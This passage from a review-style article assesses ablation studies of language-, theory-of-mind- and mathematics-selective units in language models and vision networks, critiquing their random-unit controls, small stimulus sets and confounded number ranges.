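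They then ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, which is closer to an ordinary selectivity score. In the nine models tested both ways, the effect was now significant in seven for Chinese and seven for English. By these counts the difference between the languages disappeared, though Wu and colleagues describe the result as a reversal. A neuron can be highly active for a language without much affecting the model's predictions in that language.

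### Theory of mind and mathematics

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in mathematics and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The results differed between models. Removing the mathematics units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its score on a set of multiple-choice problems from 40.3% to 32.1%, whereas removing random units did not. In several other models, removing the selected units had an effect similar to removing random ones.

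Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared responses to 10 stories about a person's false belief with those to 10 stories about an outdated photograph or other record. For mathematics, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones.

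Jamaa and colleagues set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the effect on accuracy with that of zeroing a random 1%, drawn 15 times for each model, or the 1% with the lowest t values. They tested the models on three collections of theory-of-mind questions and three of mathematical or visual reasoning problems.

Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six collections. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top or the random ones. Removing the mathematics units also lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind collections more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

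These results count strongly against using this method to find units for such tasks, but the result for the bottom units is less strange than it seems. These units have the most negative t values, so they responded more to easy sums than to hard ones, although Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated units. They were selective in the opposite direction, and a model might well need them for mathematics. Units with t values near zero would be a better example of units with no preference.

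The theory-of-mind units were probably also hard to identify with only ten stories of each kind. Among units with no real preference, 1% would have a d-prime above about 1.1 by chance, so the top 1% could include many such units. Comparing the units chosen with different halves of the stories would show how many were reproducible, but the test would be very noisy with only five stories of each kind in each half.

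The mathematics comparison had plenty of examples, but the hard sums used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones used numbers from 1 to 20. A unit that responded to three-digit numbers could therefore rank highly without helping the model calculate. The experiment can't show whether the failure lies in these stimuli, in the choice of single units, or in the assumption that a small set of units performs such tasks at all.

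### What random units can and cannot control for

Removing random units from the same network is a control for causal importance, because it shows how much damage to expect from removing that many units of any kind. If removing the selected units does more damage than removing well-matched random ones, the network depends more on the selected units.

This comparison can't show whether training made the units selective, because the randomly chosen units belong to the same trained network. A unit might respond selectively to sentences before training, and later layers might then learn to use its output. Ablating it after training would seriously damage performance, even though the unit was selective from the start. Leavitt and Morcos's results with networks trained to be less selective suggest that training can also make units selective without making the network depend on them.

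To find out where the selectivity came from, a researcher still has to apply the same selection rule to a network with random or shuffled weights. Ablating the selected units in that network is usually uninformative because the network cannot perform the task in the first place. An untrained classifier with 1,000 categories labels about 0.1% of images correctly by chance, and silencing a few units will not lower this much.

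The same problem can affect trained networks that are bad at the task. Falcon-7B scored 24.8% on the four-choice mathematics problems that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, about the same as guessing. Its score would have stayed near 25% even if they had removed units that represented number very well.

One way to address this is to train a simple classifier on a network's responses and then silence some of the units it reads. Nasr and Nieder did this with their trained network, using only units that had passed the test for number. Their classifier named the number of dots correctly for 84.6% of new images, compared with 20% for guessing. Silencing all the units that preferred zero made the classifier significantly worse at recognising empty images. Silencing an equal number of other number-selective units did not affect its recognition of empty images but reduced its accuracy for images with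 dots.

This shows that the classifier relied on the zero-preferring units to recognise empty images, but not that the original network used them to recognise objects, because the classifier was added later. The same experiment could be run on a network with random weights, because training the classifier leaves those weights unchanged. It would show whether the untrained units carried usable information about zero, but Nasr and Nieder did not report that comparison.
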